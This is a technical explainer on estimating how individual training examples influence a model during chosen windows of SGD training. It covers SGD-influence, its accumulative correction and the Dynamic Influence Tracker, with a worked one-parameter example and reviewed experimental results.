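# Estimating how individual training examples influence a model during chosen windows of SGD training

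## What it means to ask about a window of training

Training data attribution measures how individual training examples, such as labelled images or passages of text, affect a model. The field grew out of the statistics of linear regression, where a single outlier can pull the fitted line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recount in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Engineers now use it to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on and explain a model's mistakes.

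Most attribution methods return one number per example for the whole of training. But training uses a few examples at a time over many steps, and an example can change the model a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) ranked examples by estimated influence, once for early training and once for late training, for two kinds of model on four datasets. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.78 on newsgroup posts down to 0.15 on handwritten digits. A single number per example would therefore lose little information for the newsgroup posts but a lot for the digits.

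A window [t1, t2] consists of training steps t1 to t2 − 1, which take the parameters from θ_t1 to θ_t2. The question "How much did this example matter in this window?" has at least three reasonable interpretations, and their answers can differ in size and even in sign.

### Stochastic gradient descent and the Hessian

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A loss function scores the model's output on an example, with higher scores for worse outputs. The gradient g of that loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that example.

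Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this move many times. At step t it takes a small group of examples, the batch B_t, averages their gradients at the current parameters and updates:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t × (average of g over B_t)

The learning rate η_t sets the length of the step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch.

Attribution also needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and H_t is its average over the batch at step t. If the parameters shift by a small amount δ just before step t, the average gradient at that step changes by about H_t δ, so the shift after the update is about (I − η_t H_t) δ, where I is the identity matrix. Later training can shrink, enlarge or redirect an early change, so the change an example causes at its own step may be quite different by the end.

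A run with one parameter can be followed by hand. Let the loss on an example x be ½(θ − x)². The gradient is θ − x and the Hessian is 1 everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway towards x and halves any earlier shift in θ. There are two training examples, a with x = 2 and b with x = 0, and each batch holds one of them. Starting from θ_0 = 0, SGD uses a at steps 0 and 2 and b at steps 1 and 3. The parameter goes to 1, then 0.5, then 1.25, and finishes at 0.625.

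### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to find an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example, keeping everything else unchanged, and comparing the two models. For SGD, "everything else" needs a precise definition. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) gave one that later work has largely kept. The second run starts from the same initial parameters and goes through the same batches in the same order, with the example removed. Where a batch contained the example, the remaining gradients are still divided by the original batch size. If the batch contained only that example, the parameters don't change at that step.

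Without a, θ stays at 0 throughout the one-parameter run, so the effect of removing a is 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. The effect is the alternative run's value minus the real run's, so a negative number means the example had pushed θ upwards.

The method takes a lot of compute because every example needs its own training run. Hara and colleagues considered this demanding even for about a hundred examples. Randomness makes even more runs necessary, since a different random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, and hence the trained model, even when the data are identical. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this explains many reports of attribution methods failing to predict leave-one-out results, because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of possible models so slightly that the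 noise of retraining can hide it. The validation experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, and the runs within a seed shared their initial parameters and batches.

Questions about a window usually concern one particular run. Fixing the seed and the batches removes most of the noise from the comparison, but the answer then holds for that run. With another seed, the same example's influence might vary differently over the course of training.

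### Why the influence function cannot tell early from late

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Suppose that training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Give one example a little extra weight ε in that average, and the minimum moves. The rate of movement is −H⁻¹g, where g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the average training loss, both taken at the minimum. Removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which gives the influence function's estimate:

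change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Koh and Liang tested logistic regression on handwritten digits, which fits these assumptions, and found that predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

Every quantity in the formula comes from the final model. Two identical examples have identical gradients there, so they receive identical scores regardless of when SGD used them. To see the error in the one-parameter run, we can treat the two uses of a as separate records with the same content, and do the same for b, so that n = 4. At the final value of 0.625, both copies of a have a gradient of −1.375, and the formula gives each a score of about −0.34. But without the copy at step 0, the run ends at 0.5, a change of −0.125, and without the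 copy at step 2, it ends at 0.25, a change of −0.375. The early copy moved θ further at the time, by 1 compared with 0.75, but three later steps each halved its effect, while only one later step halved the effect of the late copy.

The order of training examples can be ignored if the loss is strongly convex and training runs until it converges, because SGD then reaches the same minimum by any route. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that modern training meets neither condition, because neural networks have non-convex losses and large language models often pass through their data only once, without running to convergence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that as training goes on, with a learning rate that decays suitably and under several further conditions, the effect computed by differentiating through the whole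 SGD run approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the two agreed with a correlation of about 90% late in training. On this account, the influence function describes what remains after very long training, so it is of little help in working out what happened between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

Its answers also differ from leave-one-out retraining for reasons unrelated to order. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch in neural networks into five parts. Three accounted for most of it:

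- The influence function describes a small adjustment to the trained model, whereas retraining starts from scratch.
- Practical versions add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this holds the parameters near their current values.
- The final parameters are usually not at a minimum at all.

The remaining two parts, the linear approximation and the numerical solver, mattered much less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the method gives fairly accurate answers to a different question, which is how the model would change if it lost the example but kept its other predictions close to what they were. Such answers can be useful, although they still lack information about time. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on GPT-2-type language models. The high-scoring examples were on average relevant to the model's output, but they did not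 always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

### Three questions about the same window

Before comparing methods, we have to settle what they are supposed to estimate. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, observes that disagreements in this literature often come from using different counterfactuals (imagined alternatives to the real run) rather than from using better or worse estimators. He asks for three choices in advance: what to perturb, what happens to the later training data, and what to measure. For ordinary SGD on a fixed dataset, the second choice is easy because the later batches stay as they were.

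For a window, the other two choices are the removal period, the steps at which the alternative run leaves the example out, and the measurement step, at which one compares that run with the real one. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish the step at which a language model trains on a batch from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, at which they test whether the model has memorised it. They call the effect instantaneous at the checkpoint immediately after use, persistent at later checkpoints and residual at the end of training. A single use of an example can have a large instantaneous effect but almost no residual effect.

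Three readings of "influence in a window" follow from these choices.

**Question A** is what would have changed if training had skipped the example only during the window. The alternative run starts from the real parameters θ_t1 and leaves the example out from step t1 to step t2 − 1. One can measure the difference at t2, or let both runs continue with all the data and measure it at the end of training.

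**Question B** is how much the example's total effect changed between t1 and t2. The alternative run never uses the example, inside or outside the window. The answer is the gap between the alternative and real runs at t2 minus the gap at t1.

**Question C** is how far the example pushed the parameters when SGD used it. To answer it, one adds up the example's direct contributions to the updates inside the window, each equal to η_t g divided by the batch size, and ignores whatever later steps did to them. This needs no alternative run. The contributions keep the sign of removal so that all three answers are comparable.

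The following table gives the parameter after each step in the real run and in the alternative runs that questions A and B require.

| Run | θ_0 | θ_1 | θ_2 | θ_3 | θ_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Without a in [2, 4] only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Without a in [0, 2] only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Without a at any step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The window [2, 4] contains one use of a, at step 2, and one use of b, at step 3. At step 2, example a moved θ from 0.5 to 1.25, so the answer to C is −0.75. The answer to A is smaller in magnitude because step 3 comes afterward. Example b moves θ halfway back to 0 in both runs, which halves the difference between them to 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375.

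The answer to question B also depends on training before the window. Example a was already used at step 0, and by the start of the window the run without a was 0.5 below the real one. By the end it was 0.625 below, so the gap changed by −0.125. This change combines two effects within the window. The old gap shrank from −0.5 to −0.25, a change of +0.25, while the new use of a added −0.375.

The contrast is sharper across several windows:

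| Window | A, at the window's end | A, at the end of training | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −1 |
| [1, 2] | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| [2, 4] | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.75 |
| [0, 4] | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −1.75 |

The window [1, 2] is a single step that uses b. Example a does not occur in it, so A and C are both zero. B is +0.5 because that step halved the earlier effect of example a. B includes what other examples did to the example's earlier effect, so reading it as "what the example did during the window" would be wrong here.

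The windows [0, 2] and [2, 4] together make up the whole run, so we can check whether the answers for the two windows sum to the full leave-one-out effect of −0.625. B's answers, −0.5 and −0.125, do. The A answers at the end of training sum to only −0.5, because when only the first use of a is missing, the second use still pulls both runs towards 2 and halves the gap between them. That halving does not happen when both uses are missing. The C answers sum to −1.75, nearly three times that effect, because C counts each push at full strength and ignores how it fades.

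All these figures describe the parameter itself. A real model has too many parameters for that to be informative, so methods usually multiply the change in parameters by a query vector, which is the gradient of the behaviour being explained, such as the loss on a test example. The product is a linear approximation of the change in that behaviour. For a test example at x = 0, the loss has gradient 0.625 at the end of the real run, so for question A in [2, 4] the predicted change is 0.625 × −0.375, or about −0.23. The loss actually falls by about 0.16. The prediction is this far off because removing half of all the uses of a data point from a four-step run is a large change. In a run of ordinary size, one example shifts the parameters far less, so the approximation is better.

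### When to want each answer

Question A suits decisions about a stage of training, such as whether an example should have been included in a fine-tuning phase. The example is removed from that phase, and the rest of training is left unchanged. The measurement step depends on which model matters. If it is the finished model, the effect is measured at the end of training. Shrinking the window to a single step then gives trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), the target of several methods that follow one removal through the rest of a run.

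There is a case for using shorter horizons when choosing data during training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected examples by their estimated effect K steps ahead. A small or moderate K often worked as well as or better than selecting by the estimated effect on the final model, which they attribute to estimation errors building up over a long horizon. This is a reason to distrust long-range estimates, but it doesn't show that the short-term effect is the one that ultimately matters.

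Question B suits someone who cares whether the example was in the dataset at all and wants to know when its effect built up or wore off. For instance, when someone asks for their data to be deleted from the training set, the relevant comparison is with a model that never had the data, and B divides the difference into periods that add up correctly. Xu and Wu define influence in a window this way, but their study of individual histories used question A. For each of 256 examples, they left the example out for one epoch, retrained that epoch, recorded the change in loss, and repeated this for every epoch. Most examples had a steady influence, while others mattered mainly early, mainly late or erratically. An example that is important late in that study need not have a large late value under their window definition, which also includes the fading of the example's earlier effects.

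Question C takes the least computation to answer and suits diagnosis. If the loss jumps at some point in training, a natural first step is to find the examples that were pushing the parameters hardest just then, regardless of what later steps did with those pushes. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) splits an example's effect under SGD into a sum of direct gradient contributions and a second sum, in which the Hessian carries earlier changes forward. Question C is a poor guide to retraining because it keeps only the direct contributions. Over the whole one-parameter run, these come to −1.75 and the carried-forward part is +1.125, for a total of −0.625. How much the carried-forward part matters in a real network depends on the learning rate, the curvature of the loss and the number of steps that follow.

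## SGD-influence: following one removal through the rest of training

Hara and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that harm a neural network without retraining it for each example. Their 2019 method compares the actual training run with a leave-one-out run, which skips one example wherever it occurs. They defined the example's SGD-influence at step t as the difference in parameters, θ'_t − θ_t, where θ'_t comes from the leave-one-out run. This difference exists at every step, so the definition requires neither a convex loss nor convergence. Most later methods for estimating influence during a window of training start from this definition.

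A closely related quantity concerns one use of an example. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) is the change in the final model's loss when training skips the example z at step s and nowhere else. Wang and colleagues define it as

TSLOO(z, s) = ℓ(θ'_T) − ℓ(θ_T)

where T is the number of steps and ℓ is the loss on a test example. The alternative run matches the real one up to step s, drops z from the batch B_s, and then uses every later batch in full. Both Wang and colleagues and Rege trace this idea to Hara and colleagues, although the 2019 definition removes the example from every step. If training makes one pass through the data, the two definitions agree. With several passes they don't, and the main objection to the method comes from that difference.

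### From one skipped gradient to a recursion

Write Δ_t for θ'_t − θ_t. The two runs are identical until training first uses z, at step s. The real update then includes z's gradient and the alternative update omits it, so immediately afterwards

Δ_(s+1) = (η_s/|B_s|) g(z; θ_s)

This is exact. From then on, each step carries the gap forward like any other small shift in the parameters:

Δ_(t+1) ≈ Z_t Δ_t

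Here Z_t, the transition matrix of step t, is the factor I − η_t H_t from the previous section. It shrinks the gap between the runs in directions where the loss curves upwards, provided the learning rate is not too large, and widens it where the loss curves downwards, as a neural network's loss does in some directions.

Putting the two cases together gives a recursion that covers the whole run:

Δ_(t+1) ≈ Z_t Δ_t + (η_t/|B_t|) g(z; θ_t)

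The second term is present only when z is in B_t. Xu and Wu write the estimate in this form. Hara and colleagues reached the same result by working out the effect of each use separately and adding the effects:

Δ_T ≈ sum over all uses s of Z_(T−1) Z_(T−2) ⋯ Z_(s+1) (η_s/|B_s|) g(z; θ_s)

The version Wang and colleagues use has no 1/|B_s| factor because their SGD sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them.

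For a single use of an example, the only approximation is that the gradient changes linearly, by H_t Δ_t. Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error this causes in one-pass training. The bound for strongly convex losses shrinks as later steps damp the effect, but it is larger than the largest effect those assumptions allow, so an estimate of zero for every example would also satisfy it. The bound for non-convex losses, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, grows exponentially with √T. Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that does not grow with T, for a similar learning rate and under further assumptions.

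Neither kind of bound is very informative about a typical run. Deng and colleagues measured the error directly and found that it increases with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example is used, since every step adds a new linearisation error. The recursion also applies only to plain SGD, so other optimizers, such as AdamW, need a different one.

### Recording the run and working backward

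One could compute Δ_t forward during training, but this takes a separate vector, with one entry per parameter, for every example of interest. *HYDRA* (2021) describes such a method, and its training time grows in proportion to the number of examples it tracks. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the Hessians slowed it by a factor of about 1,000, so its developers also offered a fast version that sets them to zero. Without Hessians or weight decay, Z_t is the identity matrix, so earlier changes carry forward unchanged. The fast version therefore adds up the direct pushes, as in question C, and multiplies the total by the final model's query vector.

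Hara and colleagues avoided the separate vectors by working backward. Users rarely need Δ_T itself, only its product with a query vector q. The transition matrices are symmetric, so they can act on q instead of on the example's gradient v:

q · (Z_(T−1) ⋯ Z_(s+1) v) = (Z_(s+1) ⋯ Z_(T−1) q) · v

The vector in brackets on the right is the same for every training example, so one computation serves them all.

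The method has two phases. During training, it records the members of each batch, the learning rate η_t and the parameters θ_t. Afterwards it sets u = q and goes through the steps from last to first, doing two things at each step t:

1. For every example z in B_t, add (η_t/|B_t|) u · g(z; θ_t) to that example's score.
2. Replace u by u − η_t H_t u.

For a model with p parameters, H_t has p² entries, far too many to store for a large network. But the second operation uses only the product H_t u, which is the gradient of a single number, u · (average gradient over B_t), with u held fixed. Standard software can compute this product without forming the matrix. The time for the whole pass is proportional to the number of steps, the batch size and the time to compute one gradient. Storage is a bigger problem than time, because the method keeps a copy of the parameters for every step. Each new query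 vector also requires a new pass.

The one-parameter run from the previous section illustrates the procedure. The test example is at x = 0, so q = 0.625, and every batch holds one example.

| Step | Example used | u at this step | η × gradient | Added to the example's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | 0.625 | 0.625 | +0.391 |
| 2 | a | 0.313 | −0.75 | −0.234 |
| 1 | b | 0.156 | 0.5 | +0.078 |
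| 0 | a | 0.078 | −1 | −0.078 |

Example a ends with an estimated score of about −0.31 and b with about +0.47. The signs correctly indicate that removing a would lower the test loss and removing b would raise it.

### The 2019 experiments

To check the estimates, Hara and colleagues made datasets small enough for leave-one-out retraining. Each had 200 training examples, drawn from census records, newsgroup posts about PC or Mac hardware, or handwritten ones and sevens. They trained a logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight units for 5 to 20 epochs, retrained without each example in turn, and repeated the experiment 100 times with different subsets. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings.

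| Data | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence function | Network: SGD-influence | Network: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence was better in all six comparisons and nearly reproduced the true ranking for logistic regression. For the network, its ranking was far from the true one on two of the three tasks, even though the network was tiny. Hara and colleagues also compared the 20 examples that were actually most influential, ten in each direction, with the 20 the method picked. For the network trained on newsgroup posts, the average overlap corresponds to about 8 of the 20.

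The second set of experiments tested data cleansing, which the researchers had designed the method for. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR10. They scored every training example by its estimated effect on the loss over 10,000 held-out images, removed the examples with the most harmful scores and retrained. Removing 100 examples lowered the test error in 25 of 30 repetitions on MNIST and in 26 of 30 on CIFAR10. Removing examples at random, or those flagged by two outlier detectors, gave no statistically significant improvement. Removing examples chosen by the influence function gave a significant improvement, but a smaller one than SGD-influence gave.

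A version of the method that traced back only the last epoch worked about as well, and it needed stored parameters for that epoch alone. This version is a window estimate, because it answers question A for the last epoch, measured at the end of training. The main retraining test favours it, because that test also left the chosen examples out of only the last epoch, after 19 ordinary ones. However, the error also fell when Hara and colleagues left the examples out of all 20 epochs. One epoch may have been enough to find harmful examples because the effects of late uses have had the least time to fade. The result doesn't show that one epoch is enough to reconstruct an example's history.

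### One table for questions A, B and C

Each term in the sum for Δ_T belongs to one use of the example. Stopping the product at an earlier step t gives the effect of that use at step t:

I(s, t) = Z_(t−1) ⋯ Z_(s+1) (η_s/|B_s|) g(z; θ_s), for t > s

For t ≤ s the entry is zero, because the use at step s has not happened yet. The entry I(s, s+1) is the push itself, and each later entry in the row is the previous one multiplied by another transition matrix. In the one-parameter run every Z_t equals 0.5, so example a has the following table.

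| | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at step 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Use at step 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Sum of the two | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| True effect of removing both | −1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.625 |

Each of the first two rows is exact for removing that use alone, because the loss is quadratic and so the linear approximation introduces no error. The sum is correct up to t = 2 and wrong after that.

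All three questions about a window [t1, t2] are sums over this table.

**Question A**, with measurement step m, adds the uses inside the window, all read in column m:

A = sum of I(s, m) for s from t1 to t2 − 1

**Question B** takes the total of column t2 and subtracts the total of column t1:

B = (sum of I(s, t2) for s < t2) − (sum of I(s, t1) for s < t1)

**Question C** adds the first non-zero entry of each row whose use lies in the window:

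C = sum of I(s, s+1) for s from t1 to t2 − 1

A backward pass that starts at step m with a query vector gives column m for every example at once, already multiplied by that vector. Question A therefore requires one pass, which can stop at t1. Question B requires two columns, and computing each means going back to the first step of training, so even a short window late in the run requires records of everything before it. Question C requires the gradients in the window but no transition matrices.

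For the window [2, 4], the table gives the exact values for A (−0.375) and C (−0.75). For B it gives −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, while the true value is −0.125. The total effect of a grew by a quarter in this window, but the estimate shows no change.

### What goes wrong when an example comes back

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, identified the cause. When training reaches z for a second time, the alternative run has already moved away from the real one. The gradient that it skips is therefore g(z; θ'_t), taken at its own parameters, whereas the recursion uses g(z; θ_t), taken at the real ones. To first order the two differ by H_z Δ_t, where H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. Including the difference gives a corrected step whenever z is in the batch:

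Δ_(t+1) ≈ (Z_t + (η_t/|B_t|) H_z) Δ_t + (η_t/|B_t|) g(z; θ_t)

Z_t contains the curvature of every example in the batch, including z. A run without z isn't affected by z's curvature, so the extra term removes it. Shi and colleagues call the corrected method the Accumulative SGD-Influence Estimator (ACC-SGD-IE).

In the one-parameter run, the gap after step 1 is −0.5. At step 2, the uncorrected recursion halves this gap and adds −0.75 for the omitted update on example a, giving −0.25 − 0.75 = −1. But the run without a makes no update at step 2, so the old gap should carry over in full. The correction makes the multiplier 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, giving −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. Step 3 uses example b and halves both totals, so the uncorrected estimate ends at −0.5 and the corrected one at −0.625, which is the true value.

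The uncorrected sum is still the right answer to a different question. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* contains a proof that, under smoothness conditions, it is the exact rate at which the final parameters change when one slightly reduces the example's weight at every use. If we reduce the weight of a by a fraction ε at both of its uses, the final parameter changes by

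−0.5ε − 0.125ε²

SGD-influence is the first term. The second term is no longer negligible when an example is fully removed (ε = 1). For small adjustments to a dataset's weights, the uncorrected estimate is preferable.

The missing term matters more for full removal when the removed example contributes a larger share of the curvature. Suppose four examples, with x = 4, 0, 0 and 0, are all in the batch at every step, with the same loss and learning rate as before. The real run settles at 1 and the run without the first example settles at 0, so the true effect is −1. SGD-influence settles at −0.75, which is also the influence function's estimate. With n such examples, the shortfall is 1/n of the true effect, so it would hardly be noticeable in a large dataset.

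The estimate can be much worse for a parameter that only one example affects. After many updates on that example, the real run fits it closely and its gradient there approaches zero. The uncorrected recursion keeps shrinking the old gap while adding smaller and smaller terms, so the estimated gap also approaches zero. But the true gap remains, because the parameter would have stayed at its starting value without the example.

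The error also affects the three questions differently. Question C has no such error because it involves no alternative run. Question A has none if the example occurs only once in the window, as it does in any window within one epoch. For question B, every earlier use matters, however short the window is. A corrected calculation for A must include the extra term only at the uses that the alternative run skips. For example, calculating the effect at step 4 of removing a from [0, 2] requires the ordinary transition matrix at step 2, because both runs use a there. Since the correction depends on the window, a single table of corrected effects can't serve every window.

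### What the correction gains and what it costs

Shi and colleagues tested the correction on the same three kinds of data as Hara and colleagues, using logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and a two-layer network, which has a non-convex loss. They did 20 runs with different seeds, each using 400 training and 400 validation examples, and compared both estimators with leave-one-out retraining. On clean data, the average Kendall's tau was as follows:

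| Data | Network: uncorrected | Network: corrected | Logistic regression: uncorrected | Logistic regression: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For logistic regression, the estimates were already good, and the correction removed much of the remaining ranking error. The clearest gain was on the newsgroup posts. There, the overlap between the estimated and true top tenth of examples (shared examples divided by all examples in either set) rose from 0.69 to 0.94. For the network, the typical error fell by 17% on average, mostly because of a 41% fall on the digits, but the rankings barely changed and stayed far from the true ones. Repeated use therefore cannot have been the main source of the network's error in these runs, and the linear approximation is the more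 likely one.

The correction appeared more valuable when noise was added to the input features, with an average relative gain in tau of 38% for the network. Much of that average comes from the newsgroup posts, where tau rose from 0.05 to 0.11, though neither ranking would be of much use.

Longer training gives the objection better support. Shi and colleagues trained both models on the newsgroup posts for 40 epochs, with ten seeds and several batch sizes and learning rates. In the settings with the most pronounced results, the correction reduced the error for logistic regression by 1% at epoch 2 and by 86% at epoch 38. For the network, the overlap in the top tenth fell from 0.82 to below 0.7 without the correction and stayed above 0.8 with it. Across the network settings, the correction reduced the error at epoch 38 by 32% to 46%. The error grew with the number of repeats, as expected if it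 comes from repeated use. But the network's overlap on the same kind of data was only about 0.15 in the main experiment, so the training settings seem to affect accuracy more than the correction does.

The benefit for data cleansing is less certain. On CIFAR10, removing 100 examples chosen with the corrected scores gave a test error of 15.5%, compared with about 15.8% for the uncorrected scores, a small difference for an average over five seeds.

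Shi and colleagues also derived upper limits on the error of both estimators. For strongly convex losses, the limit falls in proportion to 1/N for SGD-influence, where N is the number of steps, and geometrically for the corrected version. For non-convex losses, both limits grow exponentially with √N, but the ratio of the corrected version's limit to that of SGD-influence approaches zero. These results don't support their conclusion that the corrected estimator is strictly better in the long run, because the ratio of two upper limits doesn't determine the ratio of the actual errors.

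The strongly convex bound for SGD-influence also fails for the run with four examples. That run meets the bound's conditions over the range of values that θ visits, but the error settles at 0.25 instead of falling to zero. The remainder of the linear approximation depends on the gap between the two runs, but the proof treats it as depending on the estimator's error. The remaining support for the correction is the derivation of the missing term and the experiments.

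The correction takes far more computation. The original backward pass uses a single vector u for all examples because they share the same transition matrices. With the correction, each example has its own matrices and needs its own vector, so for n examples the number of Hessian-vector products rises from about one per step to about n per step, or 400 in these experiments. Shi and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, such as applying the correction at random half of the time, restricting it to the network's last layer, or using it only in the stages of training that matter most.

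Without such reductions in computation, the method loses its advantage over leave-one-out retraining. Retraining without each of n examples in turn takes n gradient computations for every step of the original run, and a Hessian-vector product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Retraining for the same number of examples therefore takes no more computation, and it gives the exact answer.

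## Dynamic Influence Tracker: querying any window after training

SGD-influence estimates an example's effect at one step, usually the last. The Dynamic Influence Tracker (DIT), which Xu and Wu described in a February 2025 preprint, is based on estimating the effect at both ends of a window and subtracting. The user saves records during training and can then query different windows, examples and model behaviours without retraining.

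Xu and Wu call DIT the first method that works for any window. Hara and colleagues had already estimated influence in one window, the last epoch, and in 2024 Wang and colleagues had asked how to separate the influence of the same data at different stages. DIT adds a general formula and a choice of queries. The preprint's pseudocode and error bound both contain mistakes, and no revised version seems to have followed.

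### The window score

Xu and Wu ask how the parameters would have changed during [t1, t2] without an example z. In words alone, this could mean a run that skips z only inside the window, which is question A. Their formula settles the matter:

(θ'_t2 − θ'_t1) − (θ_t2 − θ_t1)

Here θ' comes from a training run without z. The formula compares how much the parameters change in the two runs during the window. Rearranging it gives Δ_t2 − Δ_t1, the change in the gap between the runs, so DIT answers question B.

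To estimate this change, they apply the SGD-influence recursion from t1 to t2:

Δ_t2 − Δ_t1 ≈ (Z_(t2−1) ⋯ Z_t1 − I) Δ_t1 + sum over uses s in the window of Z_(t2−1) ⋯ Z_(s+1) (η_s/|B_s|) g(z; θ_s)

The sum is the answer to question A, measured at t2. The term before it is the effect of the window's training on the gap that already existed at t1. When later steps shrink the gap, this term has the opposite sign to Δ_t1. It is zero if the window starts at step 0, but for any other window it depends on every use of the example before t1.

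In the one-parameter run, the two terms cancel over the window [2, 4]. The gap at step 2 is −0.5 and the two transition matrices multiply to 0.25, so the old gap contributes (0.25 − 1) × −0.5 = +0.375. The use at step 2 contributes −0.375. The repeated-use error therefore leads DIT to score example a at 0 instead of −0.125.

### Choosing a query

Xu and Wu multiply the change in parameters by a query vector, which they allow to vary over time:

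Q = q(t2) · Δ_t2 − q(t1) · Δ_t1

The choice of q determines which behaviour the score describes.

| Query | q(t) | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gradient of the loss on a test example, or the average over a test set | Change in the gap between the two runs' test losses |
| Prediction | Gradient of a model output for a test input | Change in the gap between the two predictions |
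| Single parameter | 1 in that parameter's position and 0 elsewhere | Change in the gap in that parameter |

For the loss and the prediction, the score relies on a linear approximation of the model's behaviour, in addition to the approximations in Δ. The single-parameter query doesn't need the linear approximation. Xu and Wu call this case exact, which is true of the definition, but in practice the user has only estimates of Δ_t1 and Δ_t2.

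They also propose a query for input features, which measures how the example changes the test loss's sensitivity to each part of the input. This query is a matrix with one column per feature, so it doesn't fit the definition of q as a single vector. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the backward calculation would have to carry 784 vectors, or fewer if only some pixels are of interest.

The query can also be the gradient of the training example's own loss. The score then estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it had never trained on it, which is a reasonable measure of memorisation. But this query differs for each training example, so one backward pass is no longer enough for all of them.

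Because q changes over time, a score can be nonzero even when the parameter gap stays the same. Suppose the query in the one-parameter run is the loss on a test example at x = 0. Its gradient is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.625 at step 4, and DIT estimates a gap of −0.5 at both steps. The score is

0.625 × −0.5 − 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.0625

The same parameter gap has a larger effect on the loss at step 4 because the loss is steeper there. The estimate is close to the true change in the loss gap, about −0.070, because two errors partly cancel. With the correct gap of −0.625 at step 4, the linear formula would give −0.14.

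As with question B in general, the scores for adjacent windows sum to the score for the combined window, because the terms at the shared boundary cancel. This holds for both the estimates and the true values, and for any query.

### Storing the run and working backward

Xu and Wu give the method as two algorithms. Algorithm 1 is ordinary training with a recorder attached. The user chooses a set of steps W to record, and at each step t the algorithm does the following:

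1. Draw a batch B_t.
2. Make the SGD update, which produces θ_(t+1).
3. If t is in W, save the list of examples in the batch, the learning rate η_t and the new parameters θ_(t+1).

These records are enough for plain SGD, but other optimizers also keep state, such as running averages of past gradients, which Algorithm 1 does not save. Deng and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of trajectory methods in general, which assume SGD even for models trained with AdamW.

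Algorithm 2 computes the score of one example z for a window [t1, t2]. It carries two vectors backward, u₂ for the end of the window and u₁ for its start:

1. Set the score Q to 0, u₂ to q(t2) and u₁ to 0.
2. Go through the steps from t2 − 1 down to 0.
3. At each step t whose batch contains z, add (η_t/|B_t|) (u₂ − u₁) · g(z; θ_t) to Q.
4. Replace u₂ by u₂ − η_t H_t u₂, and u₁ by u₁ − η_t H_t u₁.
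5. If t = t1, set u₁ to q(t1).
6. After step 0, return Q.

Inside the window, u₁ is zero, so the algorithm adds up the effect at t2 of each use of the example. From step t1 − 1 backwards, u₁ is nonzero, so for each earlier use the algorithm adds the effect at t2 and subtracts the effect at t1.

With the single-parameter query, q = 1 throughout, and the calculation for example a in the window [2, 4] goes as follows.

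| Step | Example used | u₂ | u₁ | Added to the score of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| 2 | a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × −0.75 = −0.375 |
| 1 | b | 0.25 | 1 | nothing |
| 0 | a | 0.125 | 0.5 | (0.125 − 0.5) × −1 = +0.375 |

The total is 0, as the formula requires.

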